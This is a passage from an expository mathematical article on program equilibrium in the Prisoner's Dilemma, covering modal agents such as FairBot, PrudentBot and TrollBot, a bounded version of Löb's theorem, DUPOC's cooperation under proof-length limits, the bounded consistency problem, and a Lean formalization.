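4. X's formula has only one input, the statement that the opponent cooperates with X. PA proves this statement for both opponents, so X makes the same move against both.
5. X cooperates with FairBot, so it also cooperates with CooperateBot.

Once PA has proved that FairBot cooperates with X and that CooperateBot does too, the two statements are equivalent in PA. X's formula therefore can't distinguish them, even though only FairBot's cooperation depends on X's.

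The theorem doesn't prevent an agent of rank 0 from cooperating with copies of itself and defecting against CooperateBot. *Yet More Modal Combat*, a forum post, discusses such an agent. One version defects if PA proves that its opponent cooperates, cooperates if PA+1 proves this but PA doesn't, and defects if neither does. We can compute the outcomes of its matches as before.

| Opponent | The agent's moves at levels 0, 1, 2 and 3 | The opponent's moves | Final outcome |
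|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of itself | D, C, C, C | D, C, C, C | Both cooperate |
| CooperateBot | D, D, D, D | C, C, C, C | The agent gets 3, CooperateBot 0 |
| FairBot | D, D, D, D | C, D, D, D | Both defect |

Two copies succeed because each defects at level 0, so PA cannot prove that they cooperate, although PA+1 can. FairBot cooperates at level 0 and then defects because the agent defected at level 0.

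The argument for such a design is that PrudentBot's choice depends on how its opponent would treat some other program, and a real opponent might notice something odd about that imagined situation and behave differently. A reply in *Yet More Modal Combat* argues that this worry has no counterpart in the formal model, and that avoiding third parties seems a very restrictive requirement. It also objects that the design loses cooperation with the weaker FairBots, and so defects against opponents that obviously cooperate. PrudentBot avoids this loss, which is substantial because FairBot is a natural opponent.

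### Why no agent does best against every opponent

No agent can get the highest possible payoff in every match if opponents can be arbitrary programs. Given any program X, let Y be the program that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. X gets at most 1 against Y, while any other program that defects against Y gets 3. X may do very well in every other match, but a programmer can still write an opponent that penalises it for any feature of its code, even its name.

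Modal agents can't use this construction because they can't respond to arbitrary details of source code, but they can penalise an opponent for what it does against a third agent. TrollBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so TrollBot cooperates with CooperateBot, which gets 2. An agent that defects against DefectBot gets at most 1 against TrollBot.

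So no modal agent can do best against both DefectBot and TrollBot. The best payoff against DefectBot is 1, which requires defecting. Any agent that gets 2 or more against TrollBot must cooperate with DefectBot, and so gets 0 in that game.

Arbital leaves it as an exercise whether TrollBot cooperates with itself. TrollBot's moves against DefectBot are C and then D forever, because DefectBot defects against itself at every level. TrollBot cooperates with itself at a given level if it cooperates with DefectBot at all lower levels. Its moves against itself are therefore C, C, and then D forever, so two TrollBots defect against each other.

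The construction also works for other pairs of agents. If modal agents X and Y make different moves against some modal agent W, then there is a modal agent that cooperates with X and defects against Y, and another that does the reverse. The first tests its opponent's move against W, as TrollBot tests the move against DefectBot, and cooperates if it can prove that the move is the one X makes. The test may need a system stronger than PA, because PA might not be able to prove X's move.

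TrollBot rewards an agent for cooperating with DefectBot, which we might dismiss as perverse. WaitFairBot causes trouble without rewarding anything of the kind. For each number K there is a version of it, defined by

WaitFairBot(X) = C ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ and □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot) = C),

where □ᴷ stands for K boxes in a row. The statement □ᴷ⊥ is true below level K and false from level K on. WaitFairBot therefore defects against everyone at levels 0 to K. At a later level, it cooperates if its opponent cooperates with it at level K and at every level from there up to the one just below.

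Barasz and colleagues state that if a modal agent defects against DefectBot, it fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot when K is large enough. They leave out the proof, which they say became too long, but the levels show why it is true:

1. Let X be a modal agent that defects against DefectBot. From some level n on, X's move against DefectBot is D. Choose K to be at least n.
2. Below level K, WaitFairBot defects against every opponent, just as DefectBot does. X's move at level K depends only on what happens below level K, so X makes the same move against WaitFairBot as against DefectBot, which is D.
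3. WaitFairBot cooperates only if X cooperates at level K. X doesn't, so WaitFairBot defects at every level.
4. WaitFairBot has now made the same moves as DefectBot at every level, so X defects against it, and each player gets 1.

Other agents do better against that WaitFairBot. CooperateBot gets 2, and so does a version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+(K+1). This FairBot cooperates at all levels up to K+1 whatever its opponent does, and WaitFairBot has begun to cooperate by then. It also eventually defects against DefectBot. But it has the same problem with a WaitFairBot whose K is larger. For every modal agent, there is some opponent that exceeds its limited ability to predict.

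JustBot cooperates with X exactly when PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. FairBot uses the same condition, so the two agents make the same move against every opponent. JustBot can still be exploited by a program that cooperates only with FairBot's exact source code. PA proves that this program cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, but the program defects because JustBot's code is different. No modal agent can exploit JustBot, because modal agents treat programs with the same behaviour alike. A contest limited to modal agents would therefore rank FairBot and JustBot equally, even though other programs can exploit JustBot but not FairBot.

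Barasz and colleagues note that their results resemble earlier ones by Luca Anderlini and David Canning, who showed that there are obstacles to optimal play between Turing machines that can read each other's code. They still consider PrudentBot "good enough" against the modal agents one might expect to meet, since a TrollBot or JustBot is unlikely to arise naturally. They have no theorem to support this judgement about likely opponents. They leave open whether some weaker standard of optimality would fit their intuitions about correct decisions, and suggest that agents with quantifiers might escape some of the obstacles.

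A later commenter on the Arbital entry is more pessimistic and thinks the evidence points away from any deeply useful form of optimality for modal agents. By then, the commenter had moved most of their work on decision theory to logical inductors, which assign probabilities to statements not yet proved or refuted, and saw modal agents mainly as a way to illustrate a few basic concepts.

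## Cooperation when proofs have a length limit

Löb's theorem requires PA to prove □P → P. For two FairBots this follows from the code, because each cooperates if there is any proof that the other does. DUPOC(k) searches only for proofs of up to k symbols, so its code gives only □ₖP → P. A proof of P with k + 1 symbols would not make either program cooperate, so PA can't derive □P → P from the code and the original theorem doesn't apply.

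The proof of Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly when proofs have a length limit. It moves from "Ψ is provable" to "it is provable that Ψ is provable" and joins several proofs, and each of these steps produces a longer proof. FairBot can use a proof of any length, but for DUPOC(k) the final proof must fit in k symbols.

Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem that keeps track of proof lengths. The journal version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem* (2019), presents it as a result about any proof system with limited resources, such as the software that engineers use to verify programs.

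### What makes a proof longer

Critch measures the length of a proof in characters. Counting lines would be misleading, since a three-line proof could be too long for any computer to store.

How a system writes numbers also matters. Textbook versions of PA write 5 as SSSSS0, the fifth successor of zero. In that notation, any statement about DUPOC(k) would contain a numeral with more than k symbols, so it could never have a proof within the length limit. Critch therefore uses binary numerals, which need only about log₂ k symbols for the number k. He also lets proofs define abbreviations, so that a long expression needs to be written in full only once.

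Four rules then replace the derivability conditions. In each, A and B stand for any sentences.

1. If PA proves A in N symbols, PA also proves that A has a proof of at most N symbols.
2. A proof of A → B with a symbols and a proof of A with b symbols combine into a proof of B with at most a + b + c symbols, where c is a constant.
3. If A has a proof of at most x symbols, then the statement "A has a proof of at most x symbols" has a proof of at most E(x) symbols. PA can prove this fact about itself.
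4. If PA proves "for all k, A(k)" in N symbols, then for each particular k it proves A(k) in at most 2N + log₂ k + C symbols, where C is a constant. The longer proof repeats the general one and then fills in the number k.

The function E in rule 3 measures the proof length needed to check a proof inside the system. Proving in PA that some text is a proof requires confirming each of its steps. Critch expected E(x) to be roughly proportional to x in a well-designed system, because if each step records which earlier lines it uses, checking it mostly means comparing two strings of symbols. He gave this as an estimate, and his theorem allows for other choices of E.

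### The bounded theorem

Let P(k) be a statement about the number k, and let f(k) be a budget that a program can compute from k. Suppose PA proves, for all k at once:

if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P(k).

By the theorem, there is then a threshold k̂ such that PA proves P(k) for all k > k̂, provided that f(k) grows faster than E(c log₂ k) for every constant c.

The logarithm appears because any proof about a particular k has to include the numeral for k, whose length is proportional to log₂ k. The argument also needs PA to check a proof of about that length, which takes E(c log₂ k) symbols. If E(x) is proportional to x, the length limit f(k) only has to grow faster than log₂ k, so f(k) = k is far more than enough. A polynomial such as E(x) = x³ also grows slowly enough, because any fixed power of log₂ k eventually falls far below k. But if E were exponential, say E(x) =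 2ˣ, then E(c log₂ k) would be kᶜ, and a limit of k would be too small.

### The proof, with lengths

For DUPOC, we need the case f(k) = k. The argument uses two smaller limits besides k, s = (log₂ k)² and t = √k. For large k, s is greater than any fixed multiple of log₂ k, t is greater than E(s) if E is a polynomial, and k is much greater than both s and t. Critch chooses his limits by a general formula, but these simpler ones work here.

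A version of the diagonal lemma with a parameter gives a formula Ψ(k) that is equivalent to "if Ψ(k) has a proof of at most s symbols, then P(k)".

1. ⊢ Ψ(k) ↔ (□ₛΨ(k) → P(k)), for all k. A single proof covers every k.
2. For each k, the implication Ψ(k) → (□ₛΨ(k) → P(k)) has a proof of at most c log₂ k symbols for some constant c, by rule 4.
3. Suppose Ψ(k) has a proof of at most s symbols. By rule 2, joining it to the proof in line 2 gives a proof of □ₛΨ(k) → P(k), which is longer than s only by a multiple of log₂ k.
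4. On the same supposition, □ₛΨ(k) has a proof of at most E(s) symbols, by rule 3. For large k this is less than t.
5. Joining the proofs from lines 3 and 4 gives a proof of P(k) with at most s + t symbols plus a multiple of log₂ k. For large k the total is less than k, so ⊢ □ₛΨ(k) → □ₖP(k).
6. ⊢ □ₖP(k) → P(k), by hypothesis. With line 5, this gives ⊢ □ₛΨ(k) → P(k) for all large k.
7. ⊢ Ψ(k) for all large k, because line 1 makes Ψ(k) equivalent to what line 6 has just proved.
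8. The proof of line 7 has some fixed length N. By rule 4, Ψ(k) therefore has a proof of about 2N + log₂ k symbols for each large k. This is eventually less than s, so ⊢ □ₛΨ(k) for all large k.
9. ⊢ P(k) for all large k, from lines 6 and 8.

The steps are the same as in the original proof, but lines 4, 5 and 8 each need k to be large enough for some proof to fit within a limit. All these inequalities hold from the threshold k̂ onward. s must grow faster than log₂ k because, in line 8, the proof of Ψ(k) has to fit within the limit that appears in Ψ(k) itself.

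### Two copies of DUPOC(k)

Let P(k) be the statement that DUPOC(k) cooperates with a copy of itself. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, the search finds one and the program cooperates. PA can prove this implication from the code for all k at once. The bounded theorem then implies that PA proves P(k) for all k above some threshold. Almost everyone in the informal poll by Critch and colleagues got this match wrong.

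The search must also be able to find such a proof within k symbols, and it can because a single general proof covers all large k. Suppose, for illustration, that the general proof has a million symbols. By rule 4, the proof for a particular k has about two million symbols, plus log₂ k, plus a few more to show that k is above the threshold. This is too long for k = 1,000,000. For k = 1,000,000,000, log₂ k is about 30, so the proof uses only about 0.2% of the limit. Doubling k doubles the number of symbols allowed while adding only one symbol to the numeral for k.

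Duclaux and colleagues use the same method for DUPOC(k) against CooperateBot. PA proves in some fixed number of symbols that CooperateBot cooperates with DUPOC(k) for every k, and substituting a particular k adds only about log₂ k symbols. This match needs no self-reference, but here too the proof fits within the length limit only when k is large enough.

### Opponents with other code and other budgets

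DUPOC can also cooperate with programs that are not copies of it. Critch describes a suitable class of programs using an increasing function G. A program with budget k is G-fair if PA can prove the following about it, where ℓ is the length of its opponent's source code:

if there is a proof of at most k + G(ℓ) symbols that the opponent cooperates with it, then it cooperates.

The extra allowance G(ℓ) is needed when the two programs have very different budgets. Suppose DUPOC(m) plays DUPOC(n), and the number n has more than m digits. The statement that DUPOC(n) cooperates contains n, so it is already too long for DUPOC(m)'s budget, and DUPOC(m) defects. No threshold for m can prevent this, because n can always be larger. But a program with budget n has to contain the number n in its code, so its code is at least about log₂ n symbols long. Critch's general definition therefore adds G(ℓ) to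 the search limit, so that the limit grows with the length ℓ of the opponent's code and leaves room for the longer statement. The plain DUPOC(k) is the special case where G is zero.

Critch proved that if G grows fast enough, any two G-fair programs cooperate once both budgets exceed some threshold. The budgets don't have to be equal, and the programs can be written in different languages. If the effort needed to check a proof grows linearly with its length, G(ℓ) > 6ℓ² is enough, so the extra allowance against a 1,000-character program would be a little over six million symbols.

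The proof applies the bounded theorem to a statement about all large budgets together. Call the programs A and B, and let P(k) be the statement "A and B cooperate whenever both their budgets exceed k". Suppose P(k) has a short proof. Filling in the actual budgets, m and n, makes the proof a few times longer and adds a few multiples of log₂ m and log₂ n. The allowance G is large enough for this longer proof to fit within both programs' limits, so each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate. A short proof of P(k) would therefore make P(k) true, which is what the bounded theorem requires.

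CooperateBot is G-fair for every G because it always cooperates, so some G-fair programs can be exploited. DefectBot is not G-fair. To qualify, PA would have to prove that there is never a short proof that an opponent cooperates with DefectBot. PA cannot prove this, since CooperateBot, for example, does cooperate with it.

Small differences in what the programs search for don't prevent cooperation either. CIMCIC(k) looks for a proof of "if I cooperate, then my opponent cooperates". Critch and colleagues show that for large k it cooperates with DUPOC(k) and with a copy of itself. In the match with DUPOC(k), let P(k) be the statement that both programs cooperate, and suppose P(k) has a proof of at most k/2 symbols. A few more symbols turn this proof into the one DUPOC looks for, that CIMCIC cooperates, or into a proof of CIMCIC's conditional. Both proofs fit into k symbols when k is large,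 so both programs cooperate. The bounded theorem with f(k) = k/2 then shows that P(k) holds for all large k.

PA can prove from the code of all these opponents how they respond to proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues call such cooperation "legible". DUPOC defects against any program whose code is too tangled for it to analyse within its budget, even if the program would have cooperated.

### Programs that cooperate with some probability

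The programs so far are deterministic, but Critch and colleagues say their results mostly don't depend on the rigidity of logic. Their example is PDUPOC(k, q), a randomized version of DUPOC. It searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent cooperates with probability at least q. If it finds one, it cooperates with probability q. Otherwise it defects.

Let P(k) be the statement that PDUPOC(k, q) cooperates with its copy with probability at least q. If P(k) has a proof of at most k symbols, both programs find one and cooperate with probability q, so P(k) is true. By the bounded theorem, both programs do find such a proof and cooperate with probability q for all large k.

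If each program cooperates with probability q, the probability that both cooperate is at least 2q − 1, because the probability that at least one defects is at most 2(1 − q). If the programs' random choices are independent, the probability that both cooperate is exactly q². For q = 0.9, the general bound is 0.8 and independent choices give 0.81. For q = 0.5, the bound is 0 and independent choices give 0.25.

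With the payoffs used here, a player's average payoff is 1, plus twice the probability that the opponent cooperates, minus the probability that the player cooperates. Two PDUPOCs therefore get 1 + q each on average, whether or not their choices are independent. At q = 0.9 this is 1.9, compared with 2 for two DUPOCs. PDUPOC sometimes cooperates while its opponent defects, which never happens to DUPOC. But since PA is sound, PDUPOC cooperates only with opponents that cooperate with probability at least q, so its average payoff never falls below 1, the payoff for mutual defection.

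The example shows that the programs' moves can be random, but the reasoning is as strict as before. PDUPOC still needs a complete proof of a precise statement about a probability, and evidence that only made cooperation likely would not be enough.

### The proof in Lean

When Critch and colleagues restated the bounded theorem in 2022, they left the proof system unspecified and assumed it had certain properties, including that the work of checking a proof grows linearly with the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues instead chose a specific system, PA with two extra symbols for the moves C and D, and proved what they needed in Lean.

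| Assumption | What replaces it in the Lean version |
|---|---|
| The system can express every computable function | True because the system includes PA |
| It can write the number k in about log k symbols | True because it uses binary numerals |
| Proofs can define abbreviations | Not needed |
| The cost of checking a proof inside the system is linear | A proved bound, a polynomial of degree 16 |

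The bound in the last row is a proved version of rule 3. If a statement has a proof of at most x symbols, PA can prove that fact in at most a constant times x¹⁶ symbols. PA must also be able to prove this for all k at once, because the bounded theorem uses the rule inside PA. Proving rule 3 in Lean took 96,000 of the project's roughly 159,000 lines. An earlier stage of 23,000 lines had assumed rule 3 to derive the bounded theorem and DUPOC's cooperation with itself.

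A polynomial bound of degree 16 is much weaker than a linear one, but it is enough here because the argument applies rule 3 only to proofs whose length is a power of log₂ k, such as the limit s = (log₂ k)² above. Raising s to the 16th power gives (log₂ k)³², which is still smaller than √k when k is large enough. Critch's 2016 theorem already covered this case, since its condition on the budget is stated for a general E.

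Calculating a threshold from the polynomial bound would give an enormous number. Suppose PA needed exactly x¹⁶ symbols to check a proof of x symbols, and only had to check a proof of log₂ k symbols. The check would take (log₂ k)¹⁶ symbols, which stays below k only from about k = 3 × 10³² onwards. Two DUPOCs may need a much smaller k, because the polynomial is only an upper limit and the check may take far fewer symbols.

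Language-model agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the Lean code over about two months, while Duclaux and colleagues designed the definitions, the statements and the overall structure. Lean's kernel, a small program that checks every step, accepted all of the roughly 11,000 theorems and lemmas, so readers don't have to trust the agents. The kernel can't check whether a definition expresses what its designers intended, so Duclaux and colleagues list ten definitions that readers need to inspect, including those of proof length, bounded provability and what a program plays. They also rely on an existing Lean library for the basic logic.

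To their knowledge, this is the first machine-checked treatment of programs with limited proof searches. In an earlier workshop paper, according to Levine, the same group proved a version of the bounded theorem in a proof system they designed.

### The unknown threshold and a gap in the proof

The theorem implies that two copies of DUPOC(k) cooperate once k is large enough, but nobody has calculated how large. Part of the argument by Duclaux and colleagues uses Gödel's completeness theorem, which shows that certain proofs exist without giving their length. The threshold also depends on the notation for proofs and how their length is measured. For example, Duclaux and colleagues count the full list of formulas at every step, which can make a proof much longer than it would be in a more compact notation.

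Levine lists the problem among open questions for mathematicians. The general question about Löb's theorem is how many symbols the shortest proof of P might need if □P → P has a proof of k symbols. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would, in Levine's words, turn the argument "from a possibility theorem into a budget". A more specific task is to find an explicit threshold for two copies of the program in one particular system. As a first step, Levine suggests running a limited proof search in a weak system and recording the smallest k at which two given programs cooperate.

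The problem refers to a "repaired" cooperation argument. While checking this problem for Levine, OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol found a gap in the published proof of Critch's theorem and proposed a repair. Critch then corrected the theorem's hypothesis in a post on X on July 28, 2026.

Levine doesn't describe the gap, but the same problem involves proving the "internal domination" that Critch's theorem requires, which suggests that the fault was in the condition on the budget f(k). The 2016 preprint requires f(k) to grow faster than certain other lengths, and its proof uses this fact inside PA, at the step that corresponds to line 5 above. That step works only if PA can prove that f(k) grows fast enough, and some true statements of this kind are unprovable in PA.

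An example shows that the theorem fails without the stronger requirement. Let P(k) be the statement that no number up to k encodes a proof of a contradiction in PA. Let f(k) be k if P(k) is true, and 0 otherwise. A program can compute f by checking the numbers one at a time. Since PA is consistent, f(k) always equals k, which grows fast enough.

PA can also prove that if P(k) has a proof of at most f(k) symbols, then P(k) is true. If f(k) is 0, there is no such proof, because every proof has at least one symbol. If f(k) is k, then P(k) is true by the definition of f. The theorem would therefore imply that PA proves P(k) for all large k, and so proves its own consistency, which is impossible. Requiring PA to prove that f(k) grows fast enough rules out this example, because PA cannot prove that this f(k) is always k.

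If this was the gap, it doesn't affect two copies of DUPOC(k), because their budget is k and PA can prove that k grows faster than any power of log₂ k. Duclaux and colleagues also state their version of the theorem, which Lean has checked, only for the budget k.

### Short proofs and long searches

The time a blind search needs to find a proof grows exponentially with the proof's length, so even a short proof can take impossibly long to find. Showing that two DUPOCs cooperate at a modest value of k would therefore not make the programs practical to run.

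Critch and colleagues acknowledge Oesterheld's earlier point that the proof search might require too much computation to be practical. They reply that the programs can try the known proof of their cooperation first, which works because that proof doesn't depend on the order of the search.

As with FairBot-like programs that use heuristics, the code must keep the full search as a fallback, because the bounded theorem applies only if PA proves that the program cooperates whenever *any* proof of at most k symbols exists.

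Trying a known proof first helps only if that proof works for the current opponent. The proof's details depend on both programs' code, so a stored proof may fail against a program written differently. Critch and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and how much the two programs may differ. They expect real systems to adapt a general proof pattern to each opponent, using heuristics like those in existing proof assistants. If the opponent defects, no proof of its cooperation exists, so DUPOC has to check every candidate before it defects too.

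Critch and colleagues conjecture that two DUPOCs with a heuristic search could run on an ordinary home computer and finish by cooperating with each other, and pose this as an open problem. The Lean formalization doesn't settle the conjecture, because it proves what the programs do without running their searches.

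## Matches that turn on a failed proof search

Löb's theorem settles a match when a proof of the outcome would bring it about. Two DUPOCs, for example, cooperate because a proof that they cooperate makes them do so. In other matches, a program makes its default move because its proof search fails, and its opponent needs to prove that the search will fail. Such a proof wouldn't cause the failure, so the theorem doesn't apply.

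When a proof search with budget k fails, PA can always prove that the search fails, but the proof may be too long for an opponent with the same budget to find. We call such a proof a certificate.

### A program that does the opposite of what it proves

Duclaux and colleagues use a program called AntiBot to show that the certificate doesn't always fit.

```
AntiBot(k):
    if some text of at most k symbols proves
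       "AntiBot(k) defects against a copy of itself":
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Let A be the statement that AntiBot(k) defects against its copy.

1. Suppose A has a proof of at most k symbols. AntiBot finds it and cooperates, which makes A false. But PA is sound, so A is true. This is a contradiction, so A has no such proof.
2. AntiBot's search therefore fails and it defects, so A is true.
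3. A certificate would prove that AntiBot makes its default move, which is just what A states. By line 1, any proof of A has more than k symbols.

A amounts to "this sentence has no proof of at most k symbols", so it is Gödel's sentence G with a length limit. Unlike G, A is provable in PA, because AntiBot's run halts, but the proof is too long for AntiBot to find.

AntiBot shows that there is no general guarantee, but it is an unusual program. It searches for a proof of a true statement that would be false if the search succeeded. More often, a search fails because the statement is plainly false, such as "DefectBot cooperates". To prove that an unlimited search for a proof of that statement fails, PA would have to prove its own consistency. If the search has a length limit, PA only has to prove that it has no short proof of a contradiction.

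### How long a proof of consistency has to be

Let Con(n) be the sentence "no PA proof of at most n symbols ends in a contradiction". By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA, if consistent, can't prove this for all n at once. But for each n, PA can prove Con(n) by checking that no text of at most n symbols is a proof of a contradiction. The length of that proof grows exponentially with n.

Much shorter proofs exist. In *Incompleteness in the finite domain*, Pudlák (2016) recounts that Harvey Friedman asked in 1979 whether the length could be polynomial in n, and that the answer turned out to be yes. The argument uses formulas of PA that define truth for limited classes of sentences. A proof of at most n symbols can only contain formulas of limited complexity, so one of these partial definitions covers all of them. PA can then show that every line of such a proof is true, and therefore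 that no line is a contradiction. Pudlák estimated the length of this argument and obtained the polynomial bound for PA.

Friedman also proved that, for some constant ε greater than 0, every proof of Con(n) has at least n^ε symbols. The argument uses the same idea as AntiBot. Let E(k) again be the number of symbols PA may need to verify a proof of k symbols.

1. Suppose A had a proof of at most k symbols. PA could then prove, in about E(k) symbols, that A has such a proof, which contradicts A. The two proofs together would give a contradiction of about k + E(k) symbols.
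2. PA can carry out this reasoning itself. If n is about k + E(k), it can therefore derive A from Con(n) in a few lines.
3. A has no proof of at most k symbols, so Con(n) has no proof much shorter than k.

The less computation it takes to verify a proof, the stronger the lower bound. With the degree-16 polynomial that Duclaux and colleagues proved for their system, n is about k¹⁶, so a proof of Con(n) needs at least roughly n^(1/16) symbols. For n = 1,000,000 that is between two and three symbols, which rules out no proof lengths of interest. An upper bound of n² would allow a trillion symbols for the same n.

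Pudlák reports tighter bounds for some systems. If a proof can name an object that has a certain property and then use the name without repeating the property, the lower bound rises to a constant times n/(log n)². Such systems also have an upper bound of a constant times n if they have finitely many axioms, but PA has infinitely many.

Even a linear upper bound might not help DUPOC unless the constant is small enough, because a program that stops searching at k symbols can't use a certificate of 3k symbols. The remaining question, which Duclaux and colleagues call the bounded consistency problem, is whether their system, an extension of PA, can prove Con(n) in about n symbols. To their knowledge, nobody has answered it.

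*The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) discusses a related difficulty for an imagined sceptic who finds only such finite statements meaningful. If she accepts only a system weaker than PA, and certain conjectures are right, any proof of Con(n) we can show her will exclude only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Such a proof may not convince her that looking for a contradiction in PA is pointless.

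### DUPOC against CupodTrollBot

CupodTrollBot(k) cooperates with everyone except CUPOD(k).

```
CupodTrollBot(k)(X):
    if some text of at most k symbols proves "X is the program CUPOD(k)":
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

When CupodTrollBot plays DUPOC(k), the statement in quotation marks is false. PA is sound, so CupodTrollBot's search for a proof fails and it cooperates, whatever the value of k. DUPOC(k) searches for a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates with it. That statement is true, but DUPOC(k) cooperates only if the statement has a proof of at most k symbols.

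DUPOC needs a proof that CupodTrollBot cooperates, which requires proving that CupodTrollBot finds no proof that DUPOC is CUPOD. PA can quickly verify that the texts of DUPOC and CUPOD differ, but this isn't enough. If PA had a contradiction a little shorter than k symbols, a few more symbols would turn it into a proof that DUPOC is CUPOD, since anything follows from a contradiction. CupodTrollBot would find that proof and defect. PA must therefore rule out short contradictions to prove that CupodTrollBot cooperates.

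Duclaux and colleagues make this precise. If DUPOC's statement has a proof of at most k symbols, their system also proves Con(n) in about k symbols, for an n only slightly smaller than k. The extra symbols are mostly for writing out the number k. The match therefore has two possible outcomes:

| | DUPOC(k) | CupodTrollBot(k) | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No certificate fits in k symbols | Defects | Cooperates | 3, 0 |
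| A certificate fits in k symbols | Cooperates | Cooperates | 2, 2 |

Only one row can be right for a given k. DUPOC does better here if it fails to find a certificate, because it then exploits an opponent that would have cooperated anyway.

The difficulty depends on how CupodTrollBot is written and on the two budgets being equal. If CupodTrollBot compared its opponent's text with CUPOD's character by character, PA would have a short proof of the result, and DUPOC would cooperate for all large k. By Pudlák's upper bound, a DUPOC whose budget was a large enough fixed power of k could find the certificate and would cooperate with CupodTrollBot(k).

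A larger budget might not be enough if the opponent searched in a stronger system such as PA+1, because DUPOC would then need to show in PA that PA+1 has no short contradiction. According to *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017), Pudlák conjectured that proofs of this kind can't have polynomial length, in which case no fixed power of k would be enough. Pudlák thinks conjectures of this type must be extremely hard to prove. The basic one says that for every system there is some stronger system whose finite consistency it can't prove in polynomial length. Proving it would also prove P ≠ NP, which remains an open problem.

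### Sixty-nine matches decided, nine conditional

Duclaux and colleagues analyzed the matches between twelve programs, all with the same budget k. There are 78 pairs, counting each program's match against a copy of itself. They proved the outcome of 69 for all sufficiently large k. For the other nine, they proved a conditional result like the one in the table above, with one outcome if a particular proof fits in k symbols and another if it doesn't. Lean has checked both kinds of result.

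All nine conditional matches involve DUPOC or CIMCIC, the only two of the twelve that cooperate exactly when they find a proof. In one of these matches, DUPOC plays DBot, which runs the other player's code against DefectBot and then makes the opposite move. DUPOC defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot cooperates, so DBot cooperates with DUPOC. To cooperate in return, DUPOC(k) would have to prove within k symbols that its own search against DefectBot fails.

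The match between CUPOD(k) and CIMCIC(k) is more complicated, because it depends on two searches. Critch and colleagues posed it as an open problem in 2022. They could exclude only the outcome in which CUPOD defects and CIMCIC cooperates, since CUPOD never exploits anyone. Duclaux and colleagues proved which conditions lead to each of the other three outcomes when k is large:

- If CIMCIC finds a proof that its own cooperation implies CUPOD's, both cooperate.
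- If CIMCIC finds no such proof but CUPOD finds a proof that CIMCIC defects, both defect.
- If neither finds a proof, CUPOD cooperates and CIMCIC defects, so CIMCIC gets 3 and CUPOD gets 0.

Either proof would yield a proof of Con(n) in about n symbols. The problem therefore remains open, but it now reduces to questions about the lengths of two proofs.

Until someone solves the bounded consistency problem, any study that needs all 78 outcomes has to make an assumption about it. Duclaux and colleagues normally assume that no certificate fits, and repeat their analysis with the opposite assumption. They call this a convention, and none of their theorems depends on it.

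Failed searches also complicate an open problem posed by Critch and colleagues. They add a third move to the Prisoner's Dilemma, "encroach", which is more tempting than defection and more harmful to the other player. They ask for a program, CDEBot, that cooperates if it can prove that both players will cooperate, defects if it can't prove that but can prove that both will defect, and otherwise encroaches. They couldn't see how to apply the bounded version of Löb's theorem, because the search for mutual defection matters only after the search for mutual cooperation has failed. Duclaux and colleagues report no progress on the problem.

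Critch and colleagues also asked for a version of the provability logic GL that tracks proof lengths, so that a computer could work out the outcomes of matches between programs with limited budgets. GL handles statements of the form ¬□P as easily as □P. But a version with lengths would have to include the length of a proof of ¬□ₖP, so it would also run into the bounded consistency problem.

### PrudentBot with a length limit

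Another of the open problems from 2022 was whether PrudentBot has a version with a limited proof search. Duclaux and colleagues answered it by writing one, PrudentBot(k). It cooperates if it finds two proofs of at most k symbols, one that its opponent cooperates with it and one that its opponent defects against DefectBot.

It is less clear that this program does what PrudentBot is meant to do. DUPOC(k) defects against DefectBot because its search fails, so in a match with DUPOC(k), PrudentBot needs a certificate, at most k symbols long, that a search of budget k fails. It needs the same kind of certificate against a copy of itself, since PrudentBot also defects against DefectBot because a search fails. Both matches therefore depend on the bounded consistency problem.

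The next table gives PrudentBot's move and then its opponent's, for large k.

| Opponent | If no certificate fits | If the certificate fits |
|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | D, C | D, C |
| DefectBot | D, D | D, D |
| CupodTrollBot | D, C | D, C |
| DIMCID | D, D | D, D |
| DUPOC | D, D | C, C |
| CIMCIC | D, D | C, C |
| A copy of itself | D, D | C, C |
| CUPOD | D, C | D, D |

Duclaux and colleagues list fourteen matches for PrudentBot, six of them conditional. If no certificate fits, PrudentBot defects in all fourteen, just as DefectBot would. The unlimited variant PlainPrudentBot, which uses PA for both of its tests, has the same problem and defects against every modal agent. A certificate would raise PrudentBot's payoff from 1 to 2 against DUPOC, CIMCIC and its own copy. Against CUPOD, it would lower the payoff from 3 to 1, because CUPOD could then prove that PrudentBot defects and would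 defect too.

The original PrudentBot avoids the problem by using the stronger system PA+1 for its DefectBot test. A program with a limited budget can also use PA+1 for one of its tests. Duclaux and colleagues write that with budgets "there is no stronger system to move to, only a larger budget", which is true of their programs because they all search for proofs in the same system. Pudlák points out that if one system proves that another is consistent, it can prove Con(n) for the other system in about log n symbols, by substituting n into the general statement.

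Suppose PrudentBot(k) uses PA for the cooperation test and PA+1 for the DefectBot test, with a limit of k symbols on each. It should cooperate with a copy of itself, by the following argument.

1. PA+1 proves, for all k at once, that PrudentBot(k) defects against DefectBot. To cooperate, PrudentBot would need a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates, which would make PA inconsistent.
2. Because one general proof covers every k, the proof for a particular large k fits in k symbols, so each copy passes the other's DefectBot test. PA can verify this for all large k at once.
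3. Only the cooperation test remains. For large k, each copy cooperates exactly when PA proves in at most k symbols that the other cooperates.
4. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, both cooperate for all large k.

The same reasoning applies to PrudentBot's match with DUPOC(k). CooperateBot still fails the DefectBot test, since it cooperates with DefectBot and PA+1 is sound. So PrudentBot depends on the bounded consistency problem only if it uses the same system and budget for both tests.

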